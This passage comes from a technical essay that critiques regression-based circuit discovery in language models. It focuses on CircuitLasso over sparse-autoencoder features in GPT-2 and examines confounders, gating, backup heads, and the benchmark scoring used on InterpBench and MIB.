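where w is layer 9's contribution along that direction. If w is independent of f₈ and has variance 0.1, while f₈ has variance 1, the regression gives a slope of 1 and explains 91% of the variance of f₉. If layer 9 adds nothing at all, the slope is still 1. The edge then records that a signal persisted, although a reader may take it for a step of computation.

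Ablating f₈ can't expose this misreading, because it does lower f₉. A better test is to remove layer 9's own contribution and check whether f₉ persists. One can also regress the change f₉ − f₈ on f₈. The slope is 0 if the layer only passes the signal on, and −0.3 if it erases 30% of it. SAEs for different layers have different feature directions, so one would first apply the layer 9 encoder to the layer 8 state and use the result as the baseline.

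Features in GPT-2 small often persist from one layer to the next. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) matched features in adjacent layers by the similarity of their directions. Between the first two layers, 86.8% of features had no close counterpart, but in later layers 60–70% persisted. The researchers counted a cosine similarity of 0.3 as close, which is lenient, so some of the persistent features may have changed considerably. They also used different dictionaries from those of Yin and colleagues.

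The clearest path in the CircuitLasso graph is of this kind. It connects "-self" features in layers 8 through 12, and Yin and colleagues label it persistence. They interpret other edges as concepts merging or dropping out. For example, a layer 10 feature responds to several "-self" words, while its child in layer 11 responds only to "himself". Layer 11 may have computed this distinction, but the two layers' dictionaries were trained separately, so layer 11's dictionary may just have a narrower feature for the same unchanged signal.

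Persistence edges can also hide computation. Suppose w is 0.3 times an independent feature g with variance 1. The regression correctly gives coefficients of 1 for f₈ and 0.3 for g. A researcher who traces only the strongest parent of each feature will follow f₈ back through the layers and miss g, the only input that layer 9 used.

### Features that stand in for missing components

A regression can also assign the influence of an unrecorded component to a recorded one that resembles it. Let u be an unrecorded component, g a recorded feature that has a correlation of 0.6 with u, and p a recorded feature that is independent of both. All have variance 1, and the network computes

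y = 0.5·u + 0.2·p.

Regressing y on g and p gives coefficients of 0.3 for g and 0.2 for p, so the false edge from g is stronger than the real edge from p.

If g drives u, altering g changes y, and the edge from g is wrong only in showing an indirect effect as direct. If g and u correlate only because they share a source, altering g has no effect on y, and the edge is entirely false.

The SAE's reconstruction error is an obvious candidate for u. An SAE trained with an L1 penalty tends to underestimate activations, as the lasso underestimates coefficients, so part of its error rises and falls with its features. According to Yin and colleagues, the GPT-2 SAEs in the CircuitLasso study were trained with this penalty.

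A missing component often affects several features at once, so correlated residuals across many features of a layer suggest a missing input. For example, if two outcomes both contain 0.5·u, their residuals after regression on g have a covariance of 0.16. Reconstruction error is easier to handle than most hidden variables because anyone with the activations can compute it by subtracting the SAE's reconstruction from the original vector. Including the error adds 768 predictors per layer in GPT-2 small, and if u is part of it, the coefficient of g falls to zero.

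### Does the penalty make the graph conservative?

The L1 penalty removes weak dependencies, which is why Yin and colleagues call their map conservative. But a real edge can be weaker than a false one, so the penalty can remove the real edge and keep the false one.

In the example with g and p, suppose the objective averages the squared error over observations. The real edge from p disappears at λ = 0.4, when the false edge from g still has a weight of 0.1. The false edge disappears only at λ = 0.6, which leaves no edges. No value of λ gives the right graph, and between 0.4 and 0.6 the graph contains only the false edge.

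The InterpBench results seem to support the claim, since missed edges account for 81% of the linear method's errors. However, the nodes in that benchmark's graphs are the model's own components, so hidden causes are less likely than in a graph of SAE features. On SAE features, the penalty did not remove the edge from hunger to "-self".

### Cancelling paths

A regression on all earlier nodes can still recover paths that cancel, such as the shortcut of −0.4 from x₁ to x₃ in the three-node chain, but only if x₂ is recorded and varies for some reason other than x₁.

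The penalty also has to be weaker than usual to keep the shortcut. With noise of variance 1 in every node and the squared error averaged over observations, the lasso drops the shortcut once λ exceeds about 0.33. If the shortcut were +0.4, so that the two paths reinforced each other, the lasso would keep it until λ reached about 0.95. Cancellation makes an edge easier to lose because omitting the edge reduces accuracy less, while the penalty for keeping it is unchanged.

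There is a more serious problem with reading such coefficients. Consider two networks in which x₂ = 0.8·x₁ + 0.6·u, where u is an unrecorded property of the prompt:

| Network | How it computes x₃ | Effect on x₃ of raising x₂ by 1 with x₁ fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling paths | 0.5·x₂ − 0.4·x₁ | 0.5 |
| Hidden common cause | 0.3·u | 0 |

Substituting the equation for x₂ into the first row also gives 0.3·u, so both networks produce the same data. In both, x₁ and x₃ are uncorrelated and the joint regression returns −0.4 and 0.5. Marx and colleagues explain that the independences in such a triangle also fit a graph in which x₁ and x₃ both cause x₂. The order of computation rules out an arrow from x₃ to x₂, but it doesn't rule out a hidden cause of x₂ and x₃. Only an intervention on x₂ can distinguish the two networks.

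Partial cancellation occurs in language models. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that late MLP layers lower the score of the token that the model currently considers most likely. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) looked for opposing components in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judged statements true or false. One or two neurons per model accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer. The study then tested 81 later components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, and 52 of them opposed those neurons. This proportion doesn't generalise to arbitrary components, because the study selected components linked to words related to the task.

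### Gates

Like attention, the MLPs in many recent models multiply one quantity by another. In all four models that Ahmad and colleagues studied, each MLP neuron's activation is the product of a gate and a second number, both of which depend on the input.

If y = a·b and a and b are independent, the regression coefficient for a is the average of b, and the coefficient for b is the average of a. When both averages are zero, both coefficients are zero, even though a and b completely determine y. This is a realistic risk for neurons and residual-stream coordinates, which can be positive or negative. SAE features are never negative, so their averages are positive, but many are active on very few prompts. If b is a gate that is 1 on 5% of prompts and 0 otherwise, the coefficient for a is 0.05, even though the true effect of a is 1 when the gate is open. A moderate penalty would remove this edge.

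For logical gates with two independent inputs, each active on half of the prompts, the regression gives:

| Gate | Coefficient for each input | Intercept |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| OR | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| XOR | 0 | 0.5 |

The regression fits for AND and OR have the same coefficients and differ only in the intercept. The AND fit still explains two thirds of the variance, so a reasonably good fit doesn't show that a relation is additive.

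Refitting the regression on subsets of the prompts can reveal a gate. In the XOR case, the slope for one input is 1 on prompts where the other is inactive and −1 where it is active. When the gate is unknown, correlations between squared values can hint at it. For y = a·b with normally distributed inputs, y is uncorrelated with a, but y² has a correlation of 0.5 with a². Marx and colleagues cite tests that detect a joint dependence among three variables when every pair appears independent. One layer of 32,768 features has about 537 million pairs, and testing them all takes a lot of computation, so in practice one needs a shortlist.

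### Activations that never change

A regression measures how an outcome varies with its predictors, so it can't detect the influence of a predictor that stays constant. Suppose y = 0.5·a + 2·c and c is 10 on every prompt. After centring, the column for c contains only zeros, and c's contribution of 20 becomes part of the intercept. The regression returns 0.5 for a and nothing for c, even though setting c to zero would lower y by 20.

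Large language models have activations very much like this. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a few activations in LLaMA2-7B that were thousands of times larger than typical ones. The largest averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141 across texts, while the median magnitude was about 0.2. They edited four such activations in one layer and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests:

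| Treatment of the four activations | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| Set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm. Sun and colleagues conclude that the massive activations act as fixed biases that the model depends on but that carry almost no information about the text.

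These activations also draw attention to the tokens that carry them, a pattern called an attention sink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces how normalisation turns these tokens into nearly constant vectors, which makes the sinks possible. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that massive activations originate in a single layer and keep a stable direction afterwards. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which explicit, learnable biases added to models absorbed the attention that would otherwise have gone to the first token. An attention sink can therefore affect every later layer without appearing as a parent of any node.

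A component that causes damage when set to zero, but not when set to its average, is probably of this kind. Average ablation alone will miss its influence, just as the regression does.

Averaging over tokens makes the problem worse because it turns a constant activation into a variable. In GPT-2, Sun and colleagues found massive activations only on the starting token. An activation of 2,556.8 on one token averages 511 over a five-token prompt and 320 over an eight-token prompt. The average varies only with prompt length, so the regression may give it edges to every other feature that depends on length.

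### Backup components

Some components seem to matter only when another has failed. Suppose t is never negative, a primary component p copies it, and a backup b supplies whatever p leaves out:

p = t
b = t − p
output = p + b.

In normal operation b is always zero, so the regression finds an edge from p and none from b. If someone ablates p, b becomes t and the output doesn't change. Ablating b alone doesn't change it either. Only ablating both reveals that the output depends on them. Single ablations therefore suggest that neither component matters, although the regression correctly finds the edge from p.

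The best-known case is the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. After a sentence like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Earlier work had identified eight backup heads that compensate. Ablating them together with the name movers does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual ablations.

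McGrath and colleagues named this kind of compensation the Hydra effect in 2023, after finding that ablating one attention layer could make another compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect for individual heads, in one case over a million tokens. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but it was imperfect.

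*Copy Suppression* (2023) studied two heads in GPT-2 small that normally counteract the name movers. Ablating the name movers left these heads with less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the repair.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that opposition of this sort explains self-repair more generally. They change the signal in an important neuron by a dose d, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes the difference between true and false statements, and −1 swaps the two. Between −1 and 1, a later component's contribution to the right answer is approximately

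own + γ·d,

where own and γ are constants for that component and type of statement. If own is 0.5 and γ is −1, the component contributes −0.5 in the normal model, 0.5 when the signal is gone and 1.5 when it is reversed. It seems to come to the rescue, but its response to the signal has been the same throughout. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In the GPT-2 name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, all with negative γ.

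Regression on ordinary recordings has a chance of finding the edge from a primary component to its backup only if the backup already responds to the primary during normal operation. Gong and colleagues prove that a truly dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone.

The backups in GPT-2 seem to fall between these extremes. Gong and colleagues tested how well various measures rank the eight documented backups above other heads, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best measure from the intact model scored 0.665, so the backups were weakly detectable there. Their own method ablates each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. This method scored 0.941. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage,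 the score fell to about 0.40, so the method wasn't just detecting heads that matter in any damaged model.

The seven heads that follow Ahmad and colleagues' rule are good evidence against a purely dormant reserve, but they don't show whether the same is true for other tasks. The rest of Ahmad and colleagues' evidence comes from true-or-false judgments read at a single token.

### When ablation is the misleading test

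An effect is overdetermined if it has several causes, each sufficient to produce it. When two stones hit a bottle at the same moment, removing either one still leaves a broken bottle. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that single ablations systematically miss such causes. With an OR gate, for example, ablating either input changes nothing on prompts where both are active. The regression gives each input 0.5, and both edges are real, but someone who tested them only on those prompts would wrongly reject them.

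How often this happens in language models is unclear. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls redundancy ubiquitous in neural networks. Mueller also considers it common but notes that components with the same role usually each add to the result, so each has some measurable effect. In 2024, he knew of no confirmed case in a large language model where simultaneous causes were each sufficient on their own. Backup heads are not such a case because they act only once the primary component is gone.

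The choice of SAE also affects how redundant a model seems. Cho and colleagues studied features that respond to a single word or its variants. Deleting one usually lowered the model's score for that word, with a significant effect in 178 of 208 combinations of model, dictionary and layer. But with the LlamaScope family of dictionaries, the word returned to within twice its original rank in 96–98% of cases. In comparisons on the same base model, features from two other families were harder to replace. Deleting a feature may therefore have little effect because the dictionary spread the signal over several features or left some of it in the reconstruction error.

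Setting an activation to zero can strengthen its signal. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.75 on a true statement and 1.25 on the matching false one. The signal is the difference from the midpoint of 1, so it is -0.25 on the true statement and +0.25 on the false one. Setting the activation to zero makes the signal -1 in both cases, which quadruples it on the true statement and both reverses and quadruples it on the false one. Ahmad and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that standard ablations change activations by a different, uncontrolled amount on every prompt.

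The two methods can also disagree because they measure different outcomes. Mueller stresses that if A influences B and B influences C, changing A need not change C. An edge between adjacent layers means only that the parent affects the child, so a test that measures only the model's final output can reject a correct edge. In Pythia-70M, an earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a layer 3 feature with no inputs. Mueller repeated the search with that feature as the target and found a chain leading to it, from features for specific numbers in layer 0 to features for increasing sequences in layer 2.

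So an edge with a large coefficient may be real even if ablating the parent has little effect. Mueller recommends activating a component where it is normally inactive as well as ablating it where it is active. With the OR gate, turning on one input when both are off raises the output by 1. If the child responds neither to activating the parent this way nor to ablating it together with its likely substitutes, the edge is probably false.

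### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The slope changes between prompt sets, or shrinks as more properties of the prompt enter the regression | Unrecorded common cause | Add token vectors and frequently active features as predictors, then alter the parent and measure the child |
| Two features in successive layers have the same label and a strong edge | Persistence in the residual stream | Remove the layer's own contribution, or regress the change between layers |
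| The unexplained parts of many features in one layer correlate | SAE error or an omitted component | Add the reconstruction error or the missing component as predictors |
| Two nodes are uncorrelated, but the joint regression gives an edge between them | Cancelling paths, or a hidden cause of the mediator and the outcome | Change the mediator while holding the earlier node fixed |
| The coefficient is near zero, but its sign or size changes between groups of prompts | Gating | Refit with the gate open and closed, or add the product of the two inputs |
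| Setting a component to zero does great damage, but setting it to its average does none | An activation that is always on | Compare its standard deviation with its mean, on single tokens |
| A component has no edge and no ablation effect until another component is gone | Backup | Ablate the primary component first, then test the candidates again |
| The coefficient is large, but ablating the parent has little effect | Redundant causes, a backup or a false edge | Ablate likely substitutes together, and activate the parent on prompts where it is normally inactive |

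## Scoring a learned graph against circuits that are known

Scoring a whole graph requires knowing the network's true circuit. Circuits that researchers found by hand in ordinary models are a poor standard. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, tested the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small by giving one component at a time the activation it has on a different prompt. This changed the model's answer in 2.8% of cases on average for components in the circuit and 0.9% for the others, but some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. These averages leave out the first layer's MLP, which the researchers who found the circuit hadn't studied. Altering it changed the answer 99.9% of the time, so scoring against this circuit would penalize a method for correctly including the MLP.

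### Models trained to contain a circuit

Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench by training transformers to implement circuits chosen in advance. For 85 of the 86 models, the circuit comes from a short program, such as one that checks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters. A compiler called Tracr turns the program into a transformer whose circuit is known from the program. Compiled transformers are very different from trained ones because most of their weights are zero, so they serve only as templates. Each component of the template has a counterpart in a new transformer, which also has extra attention heads outside the circuit.

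Training penalises the new transformer for:

- Wrong answers on ordinary inputs.
- Responding differently from the template to an intervention. If the input is "cat" and the template's MLP receives the activation it has on "fish", the answer changes from odd to even. The same swap in the new model must have the same result.
- Responding to swaps in spare components. If a spare head receives its activation from "fish", the answer for "cat" must stay odd.

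Without the penalty on spare components, they often ended up affecting the output.

The circuits are still not perfectly known. When Gupta and colleagues set every component outside the circuit to its average at once, two of the 16 main models kept an accuracy of 100%, but a model that copies its input fell to 63% and one that outputs fractions fell to zero. Much of the fall to zero was due to strict marking, which counted an answer as wrong if it moved by 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.25, that model's accuracy was 84%. Accuracy may also have fallen because training altered components outside the circuit one at a time, which could leave backups that matter only when several change together. For 69 models added later, training altered a random half of these components at once to discourage such backups.

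Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on the 16 main models and on one that identifies indirect objects, which they call the "real" case. But that model was also trained to implement a specified circuit, in this case a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit with a whole layer for each node. It has six layers with four heads each.

### What SHD, precision and recall count

The structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of spurious edges plus the number of missed ones. Precision is the share of learned edges that are true, and recall is the share of true edges that the method found.

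In the noiseless chain, the true edges run from x₁ to x₂ and from x₂ to x₃. The lasso replaces the edge from x₂ to x₃ with one from x₁ to x₃, and plain correlation connects all three pairs.

| Graph | Spurious edges | Missed edges | SHD | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Plain correlation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% | 100% |
| No edges at all | 0 | 2 | 2 | undefined | 0% |

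The empty graph scores the same as the lasso, and plain correlation scores better than both. An SHD therefore means little without the scores of trivial methods on the same circuit.

SHD also requires a yes-or-no decision on every edge, while most methods produce a score. Gupta and colleagues avoid choosing a cut-off by reporting the probability that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen false one (the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance). Yin and colleagues report SHD but don't state their cut-offs or explain how they turn a block of coefficients between two components into a single edge. Different choices on either could change which method scores best.

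### The comparison methods

Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses pairs of prompts, one clean and one corrupted, to estimate how much each edge matters to the model's output. For an edge from u to v, the exact test would replace the value v receives from u with u's value on the corrupted prompt, then measure the change in the output. EAP approximates this change by multiplying the difference in u's value between the two prompts by the gradient of the output with respect to v's input. It needs only one set of gradients to score all the edges.

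A gradient describes only very small changes, so the approximation can fail badly. Suppose the output equals x up to a maximum of 1, and x is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The true change in output is −1, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so EAP estimates no change. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-ig) averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Here the average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the difference of −2 in x gives the correct −1.

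This matters on InterpBench, whose models have very small gradients, possibly because they were trained until they passed every intervention test. Gupta and colleagues found that plain EAP did poorly there and EAP-ig did well. ACDC, which works backwards from the output and cuts each edge whose removal makes little difference, had the best results overall, but its lead over EAP-ig was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.10). Yin and colleagues didn't include ACDC in their comparison.

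### CircuitLasso's results

Yin and colleagues averaged SHD and runtime over all 17 tasks, with three trials per task. The two right-hand columns below come from adding up the paper's per-case tables, which cover the 16 main models and list 53 true edges. These columns are not in the paper itself.

| Method | Mean SHD, 17 tasks | Mean runtime | Mean SHD, 16 tasks | True edges found, 16 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
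| Empty graph | not given | none | 3.31 | 0% |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 s | 3.08 | 33% |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 49.1 s | 2.19 | 50% |
| CircuitLasso, linear | 3.16 | 16.3 s | 2.35 | 43% |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear | 2.84 | about 60 s | 2.06 | not given |

Yin and colleagues describe the linear method as reaching "efficiency at parity of accuracy" with EAP-ig. The two methods are close in accuracy, but on the 16 main models, the linear method's SHD is only 29% lower than that of a graph with no edges. EAP-ig's SHD is 34% lower than the empty graph's, and EAP's is only 7% lower.

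The linear method has the same mean SHD as EAP-ig on 12 of the 16 models and a higher one on the other four. If the methods were equally good, all four untied cases would favour the same one an eighth of the time, so this is weak evidence that EAP-ig is better. Yin and colleagues say the methods are comparable but do not claim that they are statistically equivalent, which is appropriate for so few cases.

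CircuitLasso's precision is closer to EAP-ig's than the paper's average suggests. Averaged over cases, precision is 71% for CircuitLasso and 85% for EAP-ig. But the average counts precision as zero in three cases where CircuitLasso returned no edges, which makes its precision undefined. Pooling the edges of all 16 models gives a precision of about 76% for both methods.

The per-case tables leave out the indirect-object task, but multiplying each 17-task mean by 17 and subtracting the other 16 results gives an SHD of about 16.0 for linear CircuitLasso, 15.7 for EAP-ig, 15.3 for nonlinear CircuitLasso and 12.0 for EAP. Rounding could change these figures by about 0.1. Plain EAP therefore seems to have done best on the one circuit that came from a language model, even though it did worst overall. This task accounts for 30% of linear CircuitLasso's total SHD. Yin and colleagues don't say how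 many true edges the circuit has, so readers can't tell whether 16 errors is fewer than an empty graph would have. The number of true edges could be large, because one edge between two nodes of this circuit corresponds to 16 pairs of heads.

EAP-ig computes gradients at several points, yet it took only 1.5 times as long as EAP, so much of the runtime on such small models may be fixed overhead. If so, the threefold speed-up over EAP-ig would not carry over to large models, where it could be larger or smaller.

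### Where the errors fall

Linear CircuitLasso beats the empty graph on 11 of the 16 models. These are the other five:

| Case | Task | True edges | Found | Spurious | SHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Say whether numbers rise, fall or stay constant | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 19 | Remove consecutive duplicates | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 21 | Extract the unique tokens | 8 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| 29 | Abbreviate each word | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
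| 35 | Alternate capital and small letters | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

An empty graph would be more accurate than the learned graph in cases 13 and 21, and equally accurate in cases 29 and 35. The paper's tables are inconsistent for case 19. The reported SHD of 3.33 is worse than the empty graph's 3, but the error counts add up to 3.

Cases 13, 19 and 21 all require comparing tokens at different positions. CircuitLasso averages activations over positions before the regression, which could explain the failures. But EAP-ig uses the separate tokens and has the same error counts in cases 13 and 21, so averaging can't be the whole explanation. CircuitLasso also does reasonably well on some tasks that combine information across tokens, such as computing the fraction of earlier tokens that are "x", where it finds three of four edges.

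In case 13, each of the three methods misses every true edge and adds two spurious ones. The tables don't show whether all three add the same two edges. If they do, it would be worth checking the labels, because two different kinds of evidence would support the same connections. Altering those edges in the model would show whether they are real.

Nine of the 16 circuits have only two edges. Their tasks process each word separately, so each circuit is probably a single component with one edge from the input and one to the output. EAP-ig finds exactly one edge in each of the nine circuits, and CircuitLasso finds one edge in seven of them. This regularity may reflect how the scoring handles inputs or outputs. A circuit with one component also can't test whether a method finds connections between components, which is the main purpose of a learned adjacency matrix.

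Most of CircuitLasso's errors are missed edges, and Yin and colleagues stress that it has the fewest spurious ones. Neither fact shows much by itself, because an empty graph would have no spurious edges and all its errors would be missed edges. The difference from EAP-ig is also small. Across all 16 models, CircuitLasso has 7 spurious edges and EAP-ig has 8.7, and 5 of CircuitLasso's 7 come from case 21.

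### What parity with EAP-ig establishes

A regression on recorded activations can recover some true edges without intervening on the model or measuring any effect on its output. In very small models, it recovers about as many as EAP-ig, a good gradient method. But EAP-ig itself misses half of the edges, so matching it doesn't make a graph reliable. Two methods with equal SHD can also disagree about which edges exist. Publishing the learned edges along with the counts would show how often the methods agree.

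The name EAP-ig also covers two methods. Yin and colleagues cite a version that varies the model's input, while Gupta and colleagues cite one that varies the internal activations. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists both. On InterpBench, the activation version scored 0.81, the input version 0.71, plain EAP 0.73 and random scores 0.44. CircuitLasso may therefore have matched the weaker version of EAP-ig.

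Parity on these models is also weak evidence about graphs of SAE features. The benchmark tested only the joint regression, and no known circuit exists against which to check the layer-by-layer regressions on SAE features. Gupta and colleagues left SAEs out of their evaluation because their models have too few features for a meaningful test.

### Why semi-synthetic models may help or hurt a regression

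Several properties of InterpBench make regression easier than in a language model. Hidden common causes are less of a problem because every component is available as a node. The training inputs are random samples, which lack many of the correlations between topic, grammar and vocabulary that produce false edges in natural text. Each model also performs a single task, and training discourages spare components from influencing the output.

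Other properties make it harder. A spare component can still vary from input to input, and one spare head can influence another without changing the answer. A regression that finds this connection is correct about the network, but the benchmark counts the edge as spurious. EAP has an advantage here because it scores edges by their effect on the output. The programs also involve steps such as counting and comparing, which a linear equation may fit badly. The nonlinear version of CircuitLasso improves on the linear one in six cases, but by fewer than five edges in total.

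Plain EAP does badly on InterpBench, partly because of the small gradients, yet it does well on some ordinary language models. CircuitLasso's lead over EAP on the 16 main models may therefore come partly from the way those models were trained. EAP is also an exception to the argument of Gupta and colleagues, who call their benchmark a worst-case analysis and argue that a method which fails on such small models won't give faithful results on large ones.

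### Baselines that belong in the table

The empty graph costs nothing to compute and gives the SHD its scale. Random guessing usually does worse. If a circuit has k true edges out of m possible ones, a graph of r random edges has an expected SHD of

k + r − 2rk/m,

which is greater than k whenever fewer than half of the possible edges are true. In case 21, CircuitLasso returned seven edges for a circuit of eight. If 50 edges were possible, seven random ones would have an expected SHD of 12.8, not much worse than CircuitLasso's 11. A random graph of the same size therefore shows whether the edges carry information, even when the method loses to the empty graph.

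Comparing the lasso graph with one built from plain correlations would test whether the regression adds anything. The correlation graph links the pairs of components whose activations correlate most strongly, keeping as many edges as the lasso did. Its edges are directed by the order of computation. If it matches the known circuit as well as the lasso graph does, there is no evidence that controlling for the other components helped.

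Running the lasso on shuffled data would show how many edges it finds by chance. Separately shuffling each component's activations across prompts keeps each component's distribution but destroys the relations between components. The shuffle should move all the numbers in a component's activation together, and keep its activations on each clean prompt and the corrupted partner paired. This baseline can't detect false edges from common causes, because shuffling also removes the correlations that those causes produce.

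The table should include ACDC because it is the strongest direct-intervention method on this benchmark. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* describes a neural network that learns from many models with labelled circuits and then predicts the circuits of new ones. Including this predictor would also be informative, since it could show how much information about typical circuits improves a method's results.

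### What MIB measures instead

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) evaluates circuits in ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Their true circuits are unknown, so it measures how well a proposed circuit preserves the model's behaviour. The tasks are indirect objects, arithmetic, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. As Arad and colleagues explain, the evaluation leaves the circuit intact and gives everything else the activations from a counterfactual prompt, one that calls for a different answer. The score is

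f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the counterfactual one, C is the circuit, N is the full model, and ∅ is the empty circuit. If m is 4 for the full model, −4 for the empty circuit and 2 for the proposed one, then f = 6/8 = 0.75. The formula has the empty graph built in as the zero point.

MIB computes f for nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges, and summarises the curve in two ways. The first is the area under the curve, which is higher for circuits that answer well. It can exceed 1, because a circuit that omits components working against the right answer can outperform the full model. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which is lower for circuits that behave more like the full model. On the second measure, random scores get 0.75 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, and both EAP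 and the input version of EAP-ig get 0.03. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, EAP gets 0.15 and EAP-ig gets 0.02.

Three teams submitted eight methods to the circuit track of the 2025 shared task. One team averaged the scores of several gradient methods, and another scored whole paths from input to output. The third recomputed EAP-ig scores on resampled data and removed edges whose sign was inconsistent, much as stability selection removes edges that don't reappear. Its method matched or beat the standard ones on most tasks but did far worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B (0.45, compared with 0.14 for the input version of EAP-ig; lower is better).

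None of the methods in these November 2025 results is a regression on recorded activations, and Yin and colleagues don't report a MIB score for CircuitLasso. The benchmark accepts any importance score for each edge, so the absolute lasso coefficients could be submitted. They would need some adapting, because a regression between components doesn't use the model's answer and may rank connections highly that have nothing to do with the task. A reasonable start would be to add the model's preference for the right answer as a final node and keep only the edges on paths to it. A good score would show that the selected edges are jointly enough to produce the behaviour, though a circuit can score well with several useless edges in it.

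## What two published feature graphs show, and how they were tested

When there is no known circuit to compare it with, a graph of SAE features needs other evidence. Yin and colleagues built one such graph for GPT-2 small from the CoLA grammar sentences, and Meherab and colleagues built three for GPT-2 Medium from reasoning questions. Both papers report ablation tests, but some tests change the language model and others change only the fitted matrix.

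### Tracing the CoLA graph back from a label

Yin and colleagues start by regressing CoLA's acceptability label on the averaged features of layer 12, the last layer, and ranking those features by the size of their coefficients. For each feature they want to explain, they find its strongest parents in the matrix that links layers 11 and 12, then the parents of those parents, and so on back to layer 8. The label only determines which features they start from, since the regressions between layers don't use it.

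The researchers name a feature by collecting the words on which it is most active and looking for what they have in common. They then edit a sentence and check that the activation changes as the name implies. The punctuation feature in layer 12, for example, has an activation of 6.07 on the full stop of "He said that himself was hungry.", 3.74 on an exclamation mark, 3.47 on a question mark and zero on a comma. Other names fit less well; the "tired/weary" feature is also active on "busy" and "boring".

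The published graph starts from four layer 12 features, labeled "-self", "hunger/thirst", "tired/weary" and "ending punctuation". Only "-self" is among the five features with the largest coefficients. Yin and colleagues say they chose interpretable roots and parents, without a fixed cut-off. The graph therefore shows that interpretable paths exist in the matrix, but not how common they are. The punctuation feature may also predict the label through sentence length, which its average over tokens largely measures.

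These are the main kinds of edge in the graph:

| Parent | Child | Description in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| "-self" feature in layers 8 to 11 | "-self" feature in the next layer | Persistence |
| Two features in layer 8 | One feature in layer 9 with both concepts | Merging |
| Several "-self" words, layer 10 | "himself" only, layer 11 | Dropping |
| "hunger/thirst", layer 9 | "ate/eat", layer 10 | Cause and effect |
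| Eating, layer 8 | "hunger/thirst", layer 9 | Anti-causal |
| "hunger/thirst", layer 11 | "-self", layer 12 | Spurious |

Yin and colleagues based these descriptions on the names of the parent and child features, and did not test them by altering the parent and measuring the child. They could recognise the last edge as spurious because hunger has nothing to do with reflexive pronouns. A false edge between two features with related names would look like persistence or merging, so comparing names would not reveal the error.

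The path that looks reversed has the same weakness. An edge from eating to hunger seems backwards only because people usually get hungry before they eat. A network that has detected "ate" by layer 8 could well use that to activate a hunger feature in layer 9.

Even the clearest path, the "-self" path, is incomplete. Its layer 11 feature responds only to "himself", but that feature's child in layer 12 is active on "itself" in "This window just opens itself." and on "Myself" in "Myself saw me." The parent is inactive on those words, so other sources that the path leaves out must activate the child there.

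Yin and colleagues attribute the spurious edge to biases in the training data and suggest using such edges to find and correct those biases. That seems premature, because they fitted the regression only on CoLA. A few sentences like "He said that himself was hungry" could produce the edge, regardless of what was in GPT-2's training data.

The graph supports the descriptive claim that many features in neighbouring layers predict each other on linguists' example sentences. It also shows that a lasso can pick out interpretable feature pairs from about a billion candidates per pair of layers. The graph is therefore useful for deciding which edges to test.

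### How well the starting regression predicts

At the penalty that Yin and colleagues chose, the regression on layer 12 labels 72.77% of test sentences correctly, compared with 69.14% when the coefficients are almost zero. With coefficients that small, the regression probably labels every sentence acceptable. Its training accuracy is 70.44%, and *QFrCoLA* (Beauchemin and Khoury, 2025), which introduces a French counterpart to CoLA, reports exactly the same share of acceptable sentences in CoLA's training set. In the two development sets, the share is 69.26% and 68.60%.

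The features of layer 12 therefore improve accuracy by about 3.6 percentage points over guessing. The labels of CoLA's official test sets are private, so only 1,043 sentences outside the training set have public labels. The gain is about 38 sentences if the test used all of them, or about 19 if it used only the 527 from the same sources as the training data. Both numbers are slightly inflated, because the penalty was chosen from five options for its test accuracy.

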